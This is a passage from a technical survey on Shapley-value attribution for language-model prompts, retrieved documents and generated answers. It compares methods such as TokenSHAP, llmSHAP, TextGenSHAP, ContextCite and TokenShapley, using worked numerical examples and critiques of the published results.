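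Longer texts may also need more calls per word. Leverage SHAP's error bound grows with γ, which is large when an additive model fits poorly. In SPEX's film-review tests, additive surrogates explained 84% of the variation in DistilBERT's output for reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 68% for reviews of 32 to 63 words. The ratio of unexplained to explained variation rose from 0.19 to 0.47. Those tests weighted coalitions differently than KernelSHAP's regression does, and pairing removes some of the unexplained part. But if γ rises similarly, keeping the same bound on the relative error would take roughly two and a half times as many calls per word.

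## Prompts, retrieved documents and generated text (2023–2026)

A film-review classifier returns a number that can serve directly as the value function, but a language model that answers a question returns text, which has to be converted into a number before computing Shapley values. The choice of conversion, like the choice of a replacement for missing words, determines the cooperative game that the Shapley values describe. It also determines how much computation each model call takes.

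### Two ways to turn an answer into a number

One way is to keep the original answer fixed. The program runs the model on the full prompt, stores the answer y, and then calculates how probable the model finds that same answer when only the coalition S of the prompt is present:

$$v(S)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,S)$$

Here y_t is the answer's t-th token and y_{<t} are the tokens before it. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses this function with documents as the players and the question always included. For SPEX, Kang and colleagues average over the answer's tokens instead of summing, which rescales all the scores for an answer but doesn't change their ranking.

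The other way is to let the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar it is to the original.

| | Log-probability of the original answer | Similarity of a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| A drop means that the model | is less likely to write the same words | writes something different |
| Access needed | probabilities for a text the user supplies | generated text only |
| Work per coalition | one pass over prompt and answer | a whole answer, one token at a time |
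| Same result on every run | yes, apart from rounding | only without random sampling |

For a 200-token answer, the similarity method takes about 200 sequential steps per coalition, while the log-probability method takes one. People still use the similarity method because many commercial services return only text.

A weakness of the log-probability in long answers is that a document gets little credit for words the model can predict from earlier in the answer. For example, if the answer is "The architect was Maria Lind. Lind was born in Norway.", the model can easily predict the second "Lind" from the first without any document. A document that supplied the name therefore gets credit almost entirely through the first mention.

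The similarity score for two answers depends on the measure used. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of two answers with the same meaning, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The answers share three of their five words, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 if all words count equally. Inserting "not" into the first answer reverses its meaning, but its similarity to the original is 0.91. Comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers meant to represent meaning) may avoid such errors, but it makes the scores depend on a second model.

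### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use similarity, so their method works with any model that returns text:

1. Split the prompt into tokens or longer pieces, and store the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make every version of the prompt with one token missing, and add a random sample of other subsets. A *sampling ratio* sets the total as a share of all subsets.
3. Generate an answer to each version.
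4. Compute its cosine similarity to the original answer, using word counts that give rare words more weight.
5. Score each token by the average similarity of the versions that contain it minus the average of those that don't, and normalise the scores.

Step 5 does not compute Shapley values. If the sample includes all subsets, it weights every coalition equally and so yields Banzhaf values. These equal the Shapley values when words interact only in pairs, but each word in "over the moon" would get 0.15 before normalisation instead of its Shapley value of 0.2. If the sample contains only the versions with one token missing, the ranking is the same as the leave-one-out ranking, because a token's score decreases linearly as the similarity without that token rises.

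The sampling ratio also keeps the cost exponential. A ratio of 0.4 means 409 generated answers for ten tokens and about 419,000 for twenty. (The published pseudocode takes a minimum where it needs a maximum, so as printed it would never draw a random subset.)

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from a collection of instructions. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Asking a language model to rate the words gave a difference of 0.019, and assigning random scores gave 0.017. Random scores should show no difference on average, so noise alone produced a difference about half as large as TokenSHAP's. They did not compare TokenSHAP with leave-one-out, the obvious alternative.

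A second experiment in the TokenSHAP paper compared estimates at different sampling ratios with values computed from all subsets. Always including the prompts with one token missing kept the estimates stable at low ratios, and adding random subsets improved them only at ratios of about 0.4 and above. For a prompt of ordinary length, such ratios require too many model calls, so in practice TokenSHAP is close to leave-one-out. The abstract claims better agreement with human judgement, but neither experiment involved human ratings.

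### When the same prompt gets different answers

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so v(S) can change from one call to the next. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which axioms survive this for four methods:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Calls for 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, new answer each time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
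| All coalitions, stored answers | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three players | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

Efficiency, the property that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), holds because each partial coalition's value cancels out across different words' scores. If the model generates a new answer each time a coalition is evaluated, the values don't cancel and efficiency fails. Storing and reusing each coalition's answer restores the cancellation and cuts the number of calls by a factor of n.

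The "yes" for the dummy axiom is a weaker guarantee than it seems. Naudot and colleagues guarantee a score of zero only if the word is *observed* to change nothing in any coalition, which rarely happens when answers are random. For example, if random answers add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every v(S) for "not good film", the score for "film" would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 even if the word had no effect on the model.

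Storing answers doesn't reduce this error, because each coalition appears only once in the formula for a single word and so no stored answer cancels out. Stored answers do make the errors of different words offset one another in the total, which can therefore look exact while the individual scores are noisy. Using the saved calls to draw more answers reduces the noise. For three words, requesting a new answer each time takes 24 calls, while reusing stored answers takes 8. Drawing three answers per coalition and storing their average also takes 24 calls, reduces the standard deviation for "film" to 0.04, and satisfies efficiency.

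All the axioms still hold on average over many runs when the model generates a new answer each time. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum, so a word's expected score is its Shapley value in the game where v(S) is the *expected* similarity. The randomness of the answers therefore adds sampling noise, as permutation sampling already does. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers may lead users to think the model behaves more predictably than it does.

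Their sliding window computes Shapley values among w neighbouring players and averages over the windows that contain each player. L-Shapley also uses windows, but it removes everything outside them, whereas llmSHAP leaves everything outside in place. In "Nobody I know would call this film good", a window of three therefore gives "Nobody" and "good" their leave-one-out scores of −1.4 and −0.4, which count the negation twice. (The published example of a violated axiom leaves out the players outside the window, contrary to the algorithm, but the corrected numbers violate both axioms as well.)

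Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1-mini by asking which disease a patient with four to ten listed symptoms most likely had. They used the scores from all coalitions with new answers as the reference. Across different numbers of symptoms, agreement with the reference was most stable for the version with stored answers, less stable for the sliding window, and least stable for leave-one-out. Running time grew exponentially for the two versions that use all coalitions and about linearly for the other two. The reference scores came from a single random draw, so part of every method's disagreement was noise in the reference.

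### Larger players for longer prompts

Prompts with thousands of tokens rule out exact values and make even rough estimates expensive. Most methods therefore use larger players. Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens, made up of ten documents with ten sentences of 20 tokens each:

| Players | Number | Leave-one-out | 25 random orders | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,000 | 2,001 calls | 49,977 calls | about 10^602 |
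| Sentences | 100 | 101 calls | 2,477 calls | about 10^30 |
| Documents | 10 | 11 calls | 227 calls | 1,024 |

With random orders, half the prompt is missing on average, so a call processes about 1,000 tokens. At one dollar per million input tokens, using 25 orders would cost about $50 to score individual tokens, $2.50 to score sentences and 23 cents to score documents. Exact values for the ten documents would cost about a dollar. If the value function needs a new 200-token answer for each call, scoring individual tokens would also require generating ten million tokens, and services usually charge more for generated tokens than for input tokens.

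A program can also score whole documents first, then score smaller units only within the highest-scoring ones. With 25 orders at each level, it could score the ten documents, then the 20 sentences in the top two documents, then the 60 tokens in the top three sentences. This takes about 2,200 model calls, less than a twentieth of the number needed to score every token.

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) works this way from passages to sentences to words, using a version of the Owen value with more than two levels. MExGen (Paes and colleagues, 2024) similarly moves from paragraphs to sentences or words. The amount of computation saved depends on the first round. If two documents contain the same fact, leave-one-out may score both zero, and the program will discard them before it reaches the words that matter. Shapley values split the credit between the two documents, so both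 are more likely to pass the threshold.

TextGenSHAP also has its own value function, which needs neither the probability of a fixed answer nor a measure of similarity. It treats each input token as a voter and the model's answer as the winner of the election. As tokens are added in a random order, a token gets credit for an answer whenever it switches the model to that answer, but no penalty for switching the model away from it. If the answer goes from "Oslo" to "Bergen" and back to "Oslo", the credit for "Oslo" adds up to more than the total to be divided, so these scores don't satisfy efficiency.

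Much of TextGenSHAP's speed comes from avoiding repeated generation. Most reduced prompts produce an answer the model has already given to another reduced prompt. TextGenSHAP stores these answers in a tree and checks in a single pass whether the new answer is among them. The model generates token by token only if the answer is new. This technique, *speculative decoding*, doesn't change the result.

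Enouen and colleagues timed Shapley attribution on questions with ten documents, using two T5 language models and one A100 processor. Ordinary permutation sampling with 100 orders took 12 to 20 hours per question. Starting with whole documents and working down to smaller units, while checking stored answers, reduced this to about an hour or less. With ten orders, the time for the larger model fell from about two hours to five minutes. For a third model, which encodes each document separately, reusing the encodings cut the time for document scores from several minutes to less than ten seconds.

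Enouen and colleagues then used the Shapley scores to re-rank the documents that a search had found. On Natural Questions, this raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5, but the model's own attention weights, which require only a single run, reached 88.4. On MIRACL, the Shapley scores lowered the area from 80.2 to 77.3. They attribute this drop to the dataset, which labels only ten passages per question. After they added labels based on a model's answers, the scores raised the area from 84.5 to 86.4.

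### Documents that repeat or complete each other

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search fetches documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. Users want to know which documents the answer came from. The documents are the players, and there are often few enough to compute exact Shapley values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does this for six documents, which form 64 coalitions, and gives each document a separate score for every token of the answer.

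Retrieved documents interact strongly because a search tends to return several texts with the same fact, and some questions need facts from more than one text. Suppose the question is where the architect of a bridge was born. Document A names the architect, B gives the architect's birthplace, and C is a copy of A. Compared with using no documents, including B with A, C or both raises the answer's log-probability by 4, and any other combination leaves it unchanged.

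| Document | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit to all coalitions | Same fit with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, names the architect | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| C, copy of A | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| B, gives the birthplace | 4 | 2.67 | 3 | 2 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to 4, the correct total, so checking their sum doesn't reveal that they ignore the two copies.

The last two columns represent ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It removes random sets of sources and fits a sparse linear model to the log-probability of the answer. If the fit weights all coalitions equally and has no penalty, the coefficients are Banzhaf values. In this example, the penalty that shortens the list of sources subtracts the same amount from every coefficient. A penalty large enough to remove A also removes C and leaves only B, although B has no effect on the answer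 by itself.

Nematov and colleagues compared Shapley values with leave-one-out, ContextCite, KernelSHAP and two sampling methods on 100 questions from each of two datasets. Each question had ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one unrelated. The estimators could use 32, 64 or 100 of the 1,024 coalitions. They measured how well each method reproduced the exact ranking and found the documents whose joint removal hurt the answer most. They consider these methods promising but conclude that redundant and complementary documents remain a significant challenge for both accuracy and interpretation. The slides *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) suggest scoring interactions between documents, as SPEX did for sentences in question answering.

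Nematov and colleagues also write that the axioms generally fail in this setting because the log-probability is not additive. This misunderstands the additivity axiom (linearity), which is about adding games together and doesn't require two documents together to be worth the sum of what each is worth alone. The values in the table satisfy all four axioms even though the documents interact.

Fairness may matter when crediting retrieved documents, because their publishers could have a claim to a share of the revenue. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a way to divide credit among the sources of an AI search engine. It uses a language model to score the sources instead of repeatedly answering the question from subsets of them, and treats full Shapley values as the standard to match. This standard makes sense for sharing revenue, but a user who wants to check an answer may be better served by the shortest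 set of documents that supports it.

### TokenShapley plays a different game

*TokenShapley* (2025) explains single words in an answer, such as a year or a name, by comparing them with stored positions in the context. For each position, a datastore holds the token that follows and the model's *hidden state*, the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token. To explain a generated token, the method looks for stored positions with similar hidden states and treats the token that follows each one as a vote for the next token. Despite the similar names, the method has little in common with TokenSHAP.

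The players are these stored positions, and the value function measures how well the vote predicts the generated token. Exact Shapley values for such games can be computed quickly, with only a sort of the positions by distance. Suppose there are three positions and the nearest one present decides the vote. If the nearest and third-nearest are followed by the correct year and the second-nearest by a wrong one, their Shapley values in order of distance are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The second-nearest has a negative value because it would decide the vote if only it and the third-nearest were present.

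None of this requires running the model on a reduced prompt. The values are exact for the nearest-neighbour vote, but they don't show what the language model would do without a passage. The method also needs hidden states, which commercial services don't provide.

*TokenShapley* reports accuracy 11 to 23% higher than existing methods on four benchmarks. In a further test, the model had to look up a value in a long list of key-value pairs. TokenShapley found the right entry in all 500 examples, as did ContextCite with 64 samples. With eight samples, ContextCite found it in 83% of cases for Llama-3 and 81% for Mistral. Simple text matching also solves this task perfectly, and it is the easiest case for a sparse linear fit because only one entry matters and the entries don't interact.

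### Answers the model already knows

A document can support an answer without affecting it if the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a programming manual that correctly describes a command the model already knows. Removing the manual doesn't change the answer, so the manual gets a low score, and a user may discard evidence that confirms the answer.

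This resembles the two copies in the bridge example, but here Shapley values don't help. In that example, each copy gets credit because some coalitions leave out the other. The model's memory acts like a copy that is present in every coalition, so the document's marginal contribution is always close to zero.

To study this, Trinh and colleagues compared models before and after training them on a set of documents. They built a dataset of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the training documents and three from documents the models had not seen. They tested ContextCite, TokenShapley and two methods based on leave-one-out: AttriBoT, which approximates the scores with less computation, and TracLLM, which searches long contexts for important passages.

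For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rankings before and after training overlapped by 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top ranks count most. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3. Trinh and colleagues also found that none of the methods could reliably show whether a passage contributed through the prompt or the model's memory.

They regard the change in ranking as a failure, since whether a passage supports an answer doesn't depend on what the model knows. But these methods measure how the output depends on the prompt, and training changed that dependence. A low score for a fact the model already knows therefore describes the model's behaviour correctly, and is wrong only if read as a measure of how well the passage supports the answer.

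Their other measure, the share of the context's benefit that disappears when the top passages are removed, is harder to interpret. On the Llama model, removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of the benefit, but removing its top three eliminated only 38%. The scores for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are also all close to multiples of one eighth, so they may come from small or heavily rounded differences in accuracy. Removing TokenShapley's top passage eliminated only 6% of the benefit, which is less surprising because TokenShapley itself never removes anything.

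A more direct test of memory compares the model's predictions with and without the whole context. *Cited but Unused* (2026) does this for the particular token in dispute, such as a date, which takes only two model calls, fewer than evaluating many coalitions would. The comparison separated answers based on the context from those based on memory with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing whole sentences instead gave 0.67 to 0.70, and scoring passages by leave-one-out and related methods gave 0.59 to 0.67.

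### Is there a theory for open-ended answers?

Rauba and colleagues object that they know of no well-founded theory for applying Shapley values to language models, especially for open-ended text. They consider such methods suited to tasks with a standard output format or a known correct answer. They add that two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, so comparing one answer from before a change with one from after it can't show whether the change had an effect.

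One alternative replaces one token at a time with a similar word and generates many answers to both the original and the changed prompt, 40 each by default in its code. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. The token rankings varied widely between models, with a correlation of only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test handles randomness well, but because the method changes only one token at a time, it can miss the importance of an instruction that the prompt states twice. With the default setting, a prompt of 20 tokens with one substitute each requires 840 answers.

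Shapley's theorem requires only a number for every coalition. The log-probability of a fixed answer and the expected similarity of random answers both meet this requirement, so the Shapley values exist and are unique in both cases. It remains unsettled which number should represent "the answer", and the axioms don't determine this, just as they don't determine how to fill the gap left by a missing word.

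The choice is especially difficult for models that write out their reasoning before answering. If a document is removed but the original reasoning is kept, that reasoning may still contain the document's facts and make the document seem unimportant. If the model generates new reasoning for every coalition, the answers vary more and each call takes longer. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as players, which would show how much each step contributed to the answer.
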